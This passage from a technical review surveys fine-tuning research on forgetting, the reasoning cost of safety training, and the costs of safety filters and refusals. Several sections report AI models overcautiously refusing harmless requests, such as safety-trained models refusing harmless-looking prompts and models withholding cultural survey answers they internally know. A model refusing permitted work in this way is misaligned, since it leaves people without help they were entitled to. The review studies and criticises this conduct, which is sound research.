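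The trade-off was different for other data. With programming questions and answers, a rank-256 LoRA update matched full fine-tuning on the new problems (49.8% to 49.7%) and caused less forgetting, but a rank-16 update reached only 35.8% after four passes through the data. With mathematical web pages, LoRA scored lower than full fine-tuning on new problems (20.3% to 29.3%) and caused about as much forgetting.

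A low forgetting score can also mean that the model learned little in the first place. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment with BERT, an older language model, on a series of tasks. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but full fine-tuning still had the higher final average accuracy across the tasks, 64.5% to 59.5%.

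Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its old skills. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both fitted the new task equally well, but forgot more at high learning rates. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty to LoRA to reduce the remaining forgetting, with a setting that can favour either old skills or new learning.

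Researchers often claim that newer methods improve on LoRA, but the comparisons are often weak. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, reviewed 64 papers and found only seven that clearly tuned the learning rate separately, on validation data, for both the new method and the main method it was compared with. They then tuned six methods on 7- and 8-billion-parameter language models and an image generator. The methods often achieved similar scores on the new tasks but differed more in what the models forgot. Models trained with plain LoRA most consistently forgot the least. The variant DoRA usually gave slightly higher scores on the new task and somewhat more forgetting.

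Some of the six methods deliberately preserve geometric properties of the pretrained weights, but preserving them more closely didn't reliably reduce forgetting. Li, Lu and Liu also split each weight matrix into components ordered by strength and restored some of them to their pretrained values after training. Restoring the strongest components reduced forgetting most, sometimes even when it changed the weights less than restoring weaker ones did.

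### Learning from the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy given answers. On-policy reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers and makes the successful ones more likely. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The supervised runs used correct answers from a larger model. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average drop on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

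| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
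| Qwen, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning preserved the old skills far better than supervised training in all six rows, but supervised training gained more on the new task in three of them. The old tasks included two safety tests, so supervised training may also have reduced safe behaviour.

The difference came from training on the model's own recent answers, not from the KL penalty. Removing the penalty left the results about the same, except for Llama on instruction following. Models also forgot little under supervised training when Chen and colleagues had the current model write a new set of answers before each pass through the data.

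Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation in *RL's Razor*. Many policies can solve a task, and on-policy training tends to find one near the starting model. Suppose any even digit counts as a correct label for a picture of a 4, and the model answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20% and "9" 20%. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling gives 75% "4" and 25% "8", a KL distance of 0.22 from the original. Supervised training on the label "8" aims for a policy that always answers "8", which is equally correct but has a KL distance of 1.6. They proved that, under some conditions, on-policy training with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting model.

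"RL's Razor" reports an experiment on a small network that had learned to recognise both digits and clothing. The network was fine-tuned to tell even digits from odd ones, then tested for how much it had forgotten about clothing. The KL distance from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the best measure of distance between the weights explained only 58%. In language models, KL distance explained 71%. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimise KL distance caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. A model can therefore forget little after a large change in its weights, or a lot after a small one. Chen and colleagues, however, found cases in which KL distance didn't track forgetting.

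Reinforcement learning has also caused serious forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that handles images and text on five tasks, one after another, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. GRPO and GSPO are standard reinforcement-learning methods, and CPO is the method Luo, Wang and colleagues developed.

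| Training | Each task, just after learning it | Same tasks, at the end | Eleven outside benchmarks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 34.5% | 59.5% |
| Supervised | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

Luo and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty compares the models' outputs on the wrong task. It uses the current task, but forgetting comes from changed outputs on earlier ones. Changes on the current task reflect changes on earlier tasks only if the tasks are similar. This may be why KL distance on the new task predicted forgetting better in *RL's Razor*, where each model learned a single new task. Adding the penalty to GRPO lowered the score just after learning from 59.3% to 58.7% but raised the final score from 48.5% to 52.2%. Models of other sizes didn't consistently benefit.

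CPO marks the weights that moved most during each task and penalises changes to them in later tasks. Compared with GSPO, it scored 0.4 points lower on learning new tasks but 11 points higher at the end of the sequence. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights barely raised the final score, which was 56.2%. CPO's average on outside benchmarks was higher than the original model's, although its score on one test of everyday images fell from 68% to 49%.

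### Accuracy against resistance to attack

The evidence is less favourable for adversarial images, which contain tiny changes chosen to make the model mislabel them. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) trained 231 image classifiers using seven fine-tuning methods and six datasets. On Caltech256, a set of everyday objects, accuracy on adversarial images rose to about 25% early in training and then fell to about 10%, while accuracy on ordinary images climbed to about 90%. Stopping early would therefore have preserved some accuracy on adversarial images but reduced accuracy on ordinary ones. The trade-off was mildest on CIFAR-10, whose ten categories were already familiar from pretraining, and much more severe when the task was to distinguish 200 bird species.

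On this trade-off, training only the output layer and training every weight both scored below the average of the seven methods on all five datasets used for the attacks. The best results came from BitFit, which adjusts only the constants added within each layer, and Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules around the attention layers.

Accuracy on shifted data instead rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off. Full fine-tuning did best, at 73%, and training only the output layer did worst, at 61%. Kumar and colleagues found the reverse order, possibly because the pretrained features suited this task less well, which involved recognising objects across photographs, clip art and quick drawings. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also scored each method at its best point during training, which hides any later decline, and they tested neither the two-step method nor weight averaging.

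## How much reasoning ability does safety training cost?

Like other fine-tuning, safety training can erode a model's earlier skills. The loss can be severe in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning.

The researchers fine-tuned two versions of the model, training all the weights for five passes through 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. One version used DirectRefusal, in which every response is the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other used examples from SafeChain, whose responses reason at length about the request. The researchers tested both versions on AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics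 problems), and had a separate model judge the answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

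Training on the short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than Qwen was before any reasoning training. Training on SafeChain halved harmful answers and lowered the average by 7 points. Almost half of that drop comes from three AIME questions, so its exact size is uncertain.

The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the model lost the ability to reason. It was trained with five passes through 1,000 copies of the same brief thought, so it may just have stopped thinking for long enough. The experiment also had no control model trained on ordinary material.

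Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other models built from the same Qwen model. DirectRefusal lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score from 55.6% to 40.4% and cut its harmful answers from 50.7% to 6.3%. It lowered LIMO-32B's score from 49.5% to 34.8% and cut its harmful answers from 29.5% to 1.2%. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point, but its harmful answers fell only to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points with SafeChain and became no safer, with harmful answers at 30.5%.

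### The dispute over SafeChain

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the dataset, had reported that two reasoning models fine-tuned on it became safer and kept their performance on six mathematics and coding benchmarks. Huang and colleagues noted that some of these scores had even risen, and described their own results as a contradiction. But they had used only 1,000 SafeChain examples, all harmful requests, while the full dataset has about 40,000 and includes ordinary requests too.

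A later experiment suggests that both results could be right, because SafeChain can raise some reasoning scores while lowering most of them. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on SafeChain and gave each five reasoning tests. Of the 25 scores, 21 fell, one stayed the same and three rose. All three increases were on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The average fell by 12.7 points for the smallest Qwen model and rose by 0.2 points for the largest.

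Huang and colleagues suspected that safety data harm reasoning less when they resemble the model's own writing. A DeepSeek-R1 model had written SafeChain's responses, and the DeepSeek model in their tests lost the least reasoning ability. But that model also became only slightly safer, so its loss may have been small because it learned little from the safety data.

### Rewriting the examples in the model's own words

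Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had a model restate each safety example in its own words, then trained the same model on the restatements. If a restatement ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions, they kept the original.

Their main tests used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' model. Before safety training, it averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

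| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the safety training text recovered about three quarters of the lost reasoning performance with DirectRefusal, more than half with R1-ACT and a fifth with STAR-1. For s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning average from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original text and to 60.1% with the rewritten text. The model responded safely to 82.0% of disguised harmful requests after training on the rewritten text, compared with 91.6% after training on the original.

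Xie and colleagues also found that the models whose mathematics answers differed most from the original model's had lost the most accuracy. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model that has stopped reasoning will write different answers whatever made it stop. A better test kept the number of examples at 600 and increased the share that were rewritten from none to all. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, though part of the gain may have come from replacing DirectRefusal's identical wording with more varied text.

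Training on fewer examples also limits the loss of accuracy. With the original text, accuracy was 56.6% after training on 100 examples and 16.4% after 600. Just ten DirectRefusal examples raised the rate of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%, which suggests that the model could already refuse and needed little training to do so. But the models trained on ten and on 1,000 examples complied with only about half of the XSTest prompts that look dangerous but are harmless, while the original model complied with all of them.

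### Learning from its own attempts

Rewritten examples are still fixed text, so a model that copies them gets no correction for the mistakes it would make itself. Fu and colleagues therefore trained each model on its own current answers, using on-policy self-distillation (OPSA). The teacher is a frozen copy of the model that receives a hidden instruction to refuse harmful requests or to help with harmless ones. The student receives only the request and writes an answer. At each word, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

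For example, the student might begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 80% of the time, and the teacher only 5%. Training then makes the student much less likely to begin with "Sure". Where the teacher and student already agree, training changes almost nothing. In a test with 500 harmful prompts, they disagreed most in the first ten tokens, which usually determine whether the model answers or refuses.

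This only works if the instruction changes the teacher's behaviour. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each turned an unsafe response into a safe one. Among three instructions tested on three models, those that did this more often also produced safer students.

They compared OPSA with SafeChain, which uses another model's text, and ThinkSafe, in which the model copies safe answers it wrote earlier. The table shows each method's results averaged over the five models.

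| Training | Five reasoning tests | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 68.3% | 54.1% | 0.7% |
| SafeChain | 63.8% | 41.3% | 1.6% |
| ThinkSafe | 64.8% | 17.2% | 9.9% |
| OPSA | 67.9% | 12.5% | 7.0% |

Training on the model's own text instead of another model's recovered 1 point of reasoning, and using its current answers instead of a fixed set recovered another 3. This fits the earlier finding that models forget less when they learn from their own recent answers. The comparison doesn't fully isolate these effects, because OPSA also used a more carefully chosen instruction and matched the teacher's full probabilities instead of copying single words.

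### Blocking the harmful part of an update

Some methods leave the safety data alone and restrict how training can change the weights. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, looked for changes that leave a layer's behaviour on ordinary text intact. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix W, and the columns of K are the inputs it receives when the model reads ordinary text. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

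(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK,

so the layer's output for those inputs stays the same. If the second input is always zero on ordinary text, for instance, training can change the weight on that input freely. Real inputs leave almost no direction completely unused, so Niu and colleagues allowed updates in directions that ordinary inputs barely use. They identified these directions from 1,000 examples of general questions, mathematics and code.

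The method, NSPO, was tested on two standard chat models, which started out much safer than s1.1-32B. Averaged over seven safety tests, harmful responses fell from 7.7% to 3.1% for Llama3-8B and from 10.7% to 3.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The average score on seven general tests went from 43.6 to 43.0 for Llama and from 58.9 to 59.1 for Qwen. A competing method, W-DOOR, made Qwen about as safe but lowered its score on the MATH benchmark from 75% to 37%.

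NSPO has no KL penalty. When Niu and colleagues ran the same training with neither the projection nor a penalty, the models became safe but lost general ability. Adding a KL penalty prevented most of this loss but also much of the gain in safety. Restricting the direction of the updates therefore worked better than restricting how far the outputs could move, although some trade-off remained. Using more ordinary examples to choose the directions preserved more general ability but made the models less safe, because it left fewer directions for safety training.

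*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* describes a related method, OGPSA, that works with gradients instead of inputs. It finds the weight changes that would most affect performance on small sets of helpfulness and truthfulness examples, then removes those components from each safety update. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B with supervised safety training. StrongReject measures safety, IFEval tests whether the model follows precise instructions, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

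| Training | StrongReject | IFEval | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 44.8 | 64.3 | 34.2 | 73.5 |
| Safety data only | 90.5 | 57.3 | 34.2 | 72.0 |
| Safety data and 10,000 general examples | 70.4 | 53.4 | 23.6 | 69.9 |
| Safety data, then weight averaging | 66.7 | 61.7 | 34.0 | 72.6 |
| Safety data with OGPSA | 87.4 | 63.0 | 34.7 | 73.2 |

OGPSA recovered most of the lost instruction-following and kept nearly all the safety gain. Mixing in general examples did worse than safety training alone on all four tests. But OGPSA protects only what its reference examples represent. Safety training also lowered the model's resistance to misleading changes in wording from 77.6 to 69.5, and OGPSA raised it only to 69.7.

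### When does a safety update reduce reasoning?

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, worked out when a small safety update lowers reasoning performance. Let L(θ) be the model's loss on reasoning problems with weights θ, so that a lower L means better reasoning. Let g_r be the gradient of this loss and g_s the gradient of the safety loss. A safety update with a small step size η changes the weights to θ − ηg_s. To first order, the reasoning loss becomes

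L(θ − ηg_s) ≈ L(θ) − η(g_r · g_s).

The safety update improves reasoning when the inner product g_r · g_s is positive, meaning the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and makes reasoning worse when it is negative. Young's squared tax rate does not include the sign of the inner product.

SAVeR² leaves the safety gradient alone if the inner product is positive or zero. If it is negative, the method replaces the safety gradient with

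g_s − [(g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r,

which is the closest vector that doesn't conflict with g_r. For example, if g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−3, 4), the inner product is −3 and a step of size 0.01 raises the reasoning loss by about 0.03. The corrected gradient is (0, 4), which leaves the reasoning loss unchanged to first order. If g_s were (3, 4), the method would keep it, and the same step would lower the reasoning loss by 0.03. OGPSA would remove the first component in both cases, so it also discards safety updates that would have helped.

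The approximation ignores terms proportional to η². Sun and colleagues prove that these terms limit the total loss when the steps are small, but the proof covers only the reasoning objective used in training. In practice, the method estimates g_r from a small batch of problems, keeping those that conflict least with the safety update. This preserves more of the safety gradient but leaves out the problems that most need protection.

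### Results and refusals

SAVeR² first fine-tunes the model on 100 safety examples. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which another model scores how well each response recognises the risk, avoids harmful content, stays consistent with its own reasoning and offers useful alternatives. The training also includes mathematics, coding and general problems. Sun and colleagues applied SAVeR² to three models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The reasoning column averages five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, and the safety column gives the percentage of safe responses to disguised harmful requests.

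| Model size | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Safe responses before | Safe responses after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | 56.0% | 98.0% |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 53.2% | 98.4% |
| 14 billion | 73.3 | 73.8 | 56.0% | 100.0% |

They also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. On another benchmark, the share of its answers that were safe rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share of its reasoning that met the benchmark's safety standard rose from 38% to 73%. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

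After training, the 7-billion-parameter model in the table refused an average of 47.7% of prompts across three sets of harmless prompts, up from 4.7%. Adding harmless prompts to the training lowered this to 22.3%, but safe responses to disguised requests also fell, from 98.4% to 95.6%. The main safety and reasoning scores are for the version trained without the added prompts. The SafeChain model refused only 2% of the harmless prompts but responded safely to just 59% of harmful ones. Refusing harmless requests makes a product less useful, and reasoning tests don't measure this.

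### Did any method improve reasoning?

Every method preserved more reasoning ability than ordinary safety training did, and some averages exceeded those of the original models. These gains are small, and most depend on one or two tests.

OPSA raised the average scores of two Qwen models, from 71.4% to 72.0% and from 84.0% to 86.6%. All of the improvement came from programming, and scores on the two mathematics tests fell for all five models. The larger Qwen model's HumanEval score rose from 82.9% to 93.3% with OPSA and to 92.7% with SafeChain, so learning from the model's current answers is unlikely to be the main reason for the gain.

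Xie and colleagues got a similar result when they trained s1.1-7B on rewritten refusals using low-rank updates. The reasoning average rose from 57.8% to 59.2%, and 98.7% of responses to harmful prompts were safe. Two of the four reasoning scores rose and two fell, and nearly all the gain came from about ten more correct answers on GPQA. This is still one of the best results in these studies, because the model became much safer with no clear loss of reasoning. But it doesn't show what rewriting contributed. The same low-rank training on the original refusals left every reported jailbreak score unchanged, so it seems to have taught the model almost nothing about safety.

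Scoring may also have affected Xie and colleagues' figures. They limited the reasoning and answer to a combined 5,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B scored only 19.2% on MATH500 in their tests. Niu and colleagues measured 74.8% for the same model on MATH, the benchmark that MATH500 is drawn from. Some of the apparent losses and recoveries may therefore reflect changes in the length or format of the answers.

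With SAVeR², the 14-billion-parameter model's average rose by 0.5 points. One extra correct answer on AIME24 added 0.7 points, so the average would otherwise have fallen slightly. The smallest model's average rose by 1.5 points, mainly because it solved about eleven more HumanEval problems, but its scores on MATH500 and MMLU fell.

Extra reasoning practice can't explain why NSPO preserved general ability, because Niu and colleagues trained only on safety data and used the general examples only to choose the permitted directions. Extra practice may, however, explain much of SAVeR²'s result. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model performed when Sun and colleagues removed either the reasoning problems or the gradient correction.

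| Version | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before safety training | 92.8 | 39.8 |
| Full SAVeR² | 93.1 | 33.7 |
| Without reasoning problems | 90.6 | 30.1 |
| Without gradient correction | 90.6 | 32.5 |

Removing the reasoning problems did at least as much damage as removing the correction. Even the full method lost 6 points on coding.

In their derivation, Sun and colleagues measure the safety tax against an update that uses only reasoning problems, but their experiments compare the finished model with the one they started from. They didn't train a model on the same reasoning problems without the safety data, so the extra practice may have offset a loss of reasoning ability caused by the safety data.

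## What do cautious filters and refusals cost?

Developers can also make a model safer without retraining it, by adding a filter that checks each request and blocks the risky ones. The model's weights stay the same, so a filter can't erode reasoning ability as safety training can. But it also blocks some harmless requests, and the people who made them don't get the help they asked for.

### When should a filter block a request?

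Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C the cost of blocking a harmless request and L the cost of allowing a harmful one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and allowing has an expected cost of pL. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

p > C / (C + L).

If L is 1,000 times C, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If 1,000 requests each have a 0.2% chance of being harmful, blocking them all stops about 998 harmless requests, for a loss of 998C. Allowing them all lets through about two harmful ones, for a loss of 2,000C. The rule therefore requires a filter to block all 1,000, even though most are harmless.

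The threshold falls if blocking does less harm. If blocked users get an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal, C might halve. The threshold would then drop to about 0.05%, and the filter should block more requests.

A more accurate filter can reduce both kinds of error, whereas a stricter threshold reduces one and increases the other. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the filter gives each request a suspicion score. Scores for harmless and harmful requests are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for harmless requests. For harmful requests, it is 2 with a less accurate filter and 3 with a more accurate one. The table shows the errors when each filter follows the rule.

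| Cost of allowing a harmful request | Filter | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000C | Less accurate | 16% | 16% |
| 1,000C | More accurate | 7% | 7% |
| 10,000C | Less accurate | 56% | 1.6% |
| 10,000C | More accurate | 23% | 1.2% |

When L is 1,000C, the average cost per request is C with no filter, 0.32C with the less accurate filter and 0.13C with the more accurate one. Both filters therefore lower the average cost over all requests, but raise it for harmless requests.

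### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a competing model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Anthropic model answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

At launch, Anthropic described the safeguards as "still stricter than would be ideal" and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes the many users who never ask about the restricted subjects, so it would still be below 5% if biologists and security staff accounted for 4% of sessions and the classifiers interrupted all of them. According to longform.social, Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, found that Fable switched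 to the weaker model for his routine work on detecting and responding to attacks.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a filter that, at first, deliberately blocked almost all biology requests. Harmless and harmful biology can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. The filter made Fable less useful to biologists than an unfiltered release would have, but they lost little compared with a delay, and everyone else got the model earlier.

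In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier to follow them. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework became much less likely to trigger a fallback. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered them, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

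A drop in fallbacks can come from better classification or from a looser rule, and we can't tell which from the 85% figure. In the example, the less accurate filter could block 85% fewer harmless requests (8% instead of 56%) just by raising its threshold, but it would then miss 27% of harmful requests instead of 1.6%. A sufficiently accurate filter could make the same cut without missing more harmful requests.

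Anthropic's account suggests that both played a part. The company describes the new classifier as better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends, and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research. But the launch version had also blocked a wide range of very likely harmless requests as a safety margin, and the update narrowed that margin. Separating the two effects would require knowing the share of harmful requests each version missed.

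Anthropic changed the cybersecurity safeguards in September, when it released Fable 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) describes a looser rule that lets anyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. It also reports better classification, with fewer false positives (blocks the rule doesn't intend) than Fable 5 had at launch. But Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, so Anthropic widened the safety margin. The wider margin fits the threshold formula, under which more blocking is warranted when a harmful request could do more damage.

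News reports put the improvement at about 60% but described it differently. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, which would include the effect of the looser rule. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reported a 60% reduction in false positives, which would exclude that effect. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the cybersecurity interventions.

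Information about the user can also reduce both kinds of error. A request to redesign the shell of a virus might have a 1% chance of being harmful if it comes from a stranger and a 0.01% chance if it comes from a vetted gene-therapy laboratory. A filter with a threshold of 0.1% should block the stranger and allow the laboratory. Anthropic applies this idea through verification programmes. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could, as of November, apply to use Claude Mythos, the same model as Fable with fewer restrictions.

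### Removing a skill during training

A filter works only while the developer controls the system that runs the model, because anyone who downloads the model's weights can run it without the filter. The Chinese company Moonshot AI therefore tried to limit the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro during training, before releasing the weights.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at hacking as training continued. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

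Moonshot then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81%.

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still good at hacking. It solved 81%, while its predecessor, K3, had solved only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the data therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 that further training would have brought. Moonshot said it only wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking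 ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*).

The model's other scores were good. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, which is close to the scores of the best commercial models. On the company's own test of long coding projects, the score rose from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2%. In a test designed to provoke factual errors, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% to 8.3%.

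But K3 had received much less training, so these gains don't show whether removing the security data reduced general coding ability. The relevant comparison is with the version that kept the data, as in the hacking test.

The distinction matters because Moonshot intended the loss of hacking skill, whereas a loss of general coding ability would be a side effect with no safety benefit. Even the intended loss has a drawback, because the same skill helps people find and fix flaws in their own software, which Moonshot itself gives as an argument for open models. A filter can be designed to distinguish defenders from attackers, but removing training data makes the model less useful to both.

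### Refusals on cultural questions

Many models also refuse some requests without a separate filter because developers have trained them to. A model that refuses may still know enough to answer. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how close it was to the average response in the relevant country.

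Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions, on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence. They refused 12.4% of harmless ones, such as how important family is. For OLMo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the researchers could follow the change through successive stages of training:

| After this stage | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy of answers given |
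|---|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Training on preferences | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled, while the answers the model still gave became no less accurate. This alone doesn't prove that the model could have answered the questions it refused, because those might have been the ones it would have got wrong. Zahraei and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities models assigned to the possible answers at the moment of refusal. Across the models, the answers implied by these probabilities scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers given freely. Suppressing an internal signal linked to refusal also made a model give the answer it had withheld.

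The evidence that models kept the knowledge is stronger than the evidence that the withheld answers were better. The main comparison used only 29 sensitive questions, and the difference in average accuracy disappeared on a broader set of 222.

Models were most accurate about Palestine, at 0.731, but also refused questions about it most often, at 35.2%. They were least accurate about Algeria, at 0.532. Accuracy didn't require so many refusals, since the model most accurate on sensitive questions refused them hardly more often than harmless ones. Reducing refusals wouldn't fix every problem, though, because the models answered nine of the 29 sensitive questions, mostly about gender equality, readily but inaccurately.

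### Unequal costs across languages

How much safety training reduces helpfulness can also depend on the user's language. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four models with 27 to 72 billion parameters to copies with the refusal mechanism removed. Both versions answered harmless prompts that look dangerous, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and another language model judged which answer was more helpful. The paper defines the safety cost in each language as the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the modified copy's answer.

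This design separates the effect of the safeguards from a model's general weakness in a language, because both versions share that weakness. But both versions went through the same safety training, so the measure leaves out any loss of general ability from that training.

The safeguards reduced usefulness more in most of the other languages than in English. In many cases, they also did less to prevent harmful answers. The less accurate filter in the earlier example likewise blocks more harmless requests and misses more harmful ones. In Chinese, the safeguards improved safety about as much as in English, but most models still lost more usefulness. One model lost less usefulness in some languages than in English, but only because its safeguards often failed to respond to harmful prompts in those languages.

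Refusals accounted for most of the lost performance on the hardest set of prompts. They accounted for much less on the two easier sets, because the judge often preferred the copy's answer even when both versions had answered, usually for giving more practical detail or covering more of the subject. A user who receives the less complete answer may not realise that anything is missing, and a count of refusals won't include these cases.

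## Can the sign of the effect be predicted?

The same kind of restraint has raised performance in some experiments and lowered it in others. If developers could predict which would happen, they could avoid expensive training runs that make a model worse. Young's geometric theory of the alignment tax offers one possible way to predict the effect, by measuring the model's internal representation before safety training begins.

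### Safety and capability as directions

Young's theory treats safety and a capability as directions in the representation, with the KL penalty limiting how far training can shift it. The safety gain is the distance moved along the safety direction, and the change in capability is the distance moved along the capability direction. Suppose the longest permitted shift has length 1, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If capability changes by g, the largest possible safety gain is

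ρg + √(1 − ρ²) × √(1 − g²).

Young proves that each point on this curve can be reached by some permitted shift. The table gives four such points for a cosine of +0.5 and for a cosine of −0.5.

| Aim of the training | Safety (ρ = +0.5) | Capability (ρ = +0.5) | Safety (ρ = −0.5) | Capability (ρ = −0.5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximise safety | +1 | +0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Hold capability fixed | +0.87 | 0 | +0.87 | 0 |
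| Raise both equally | +0.87 | +0.87 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Maximise capability | +0.5 | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |

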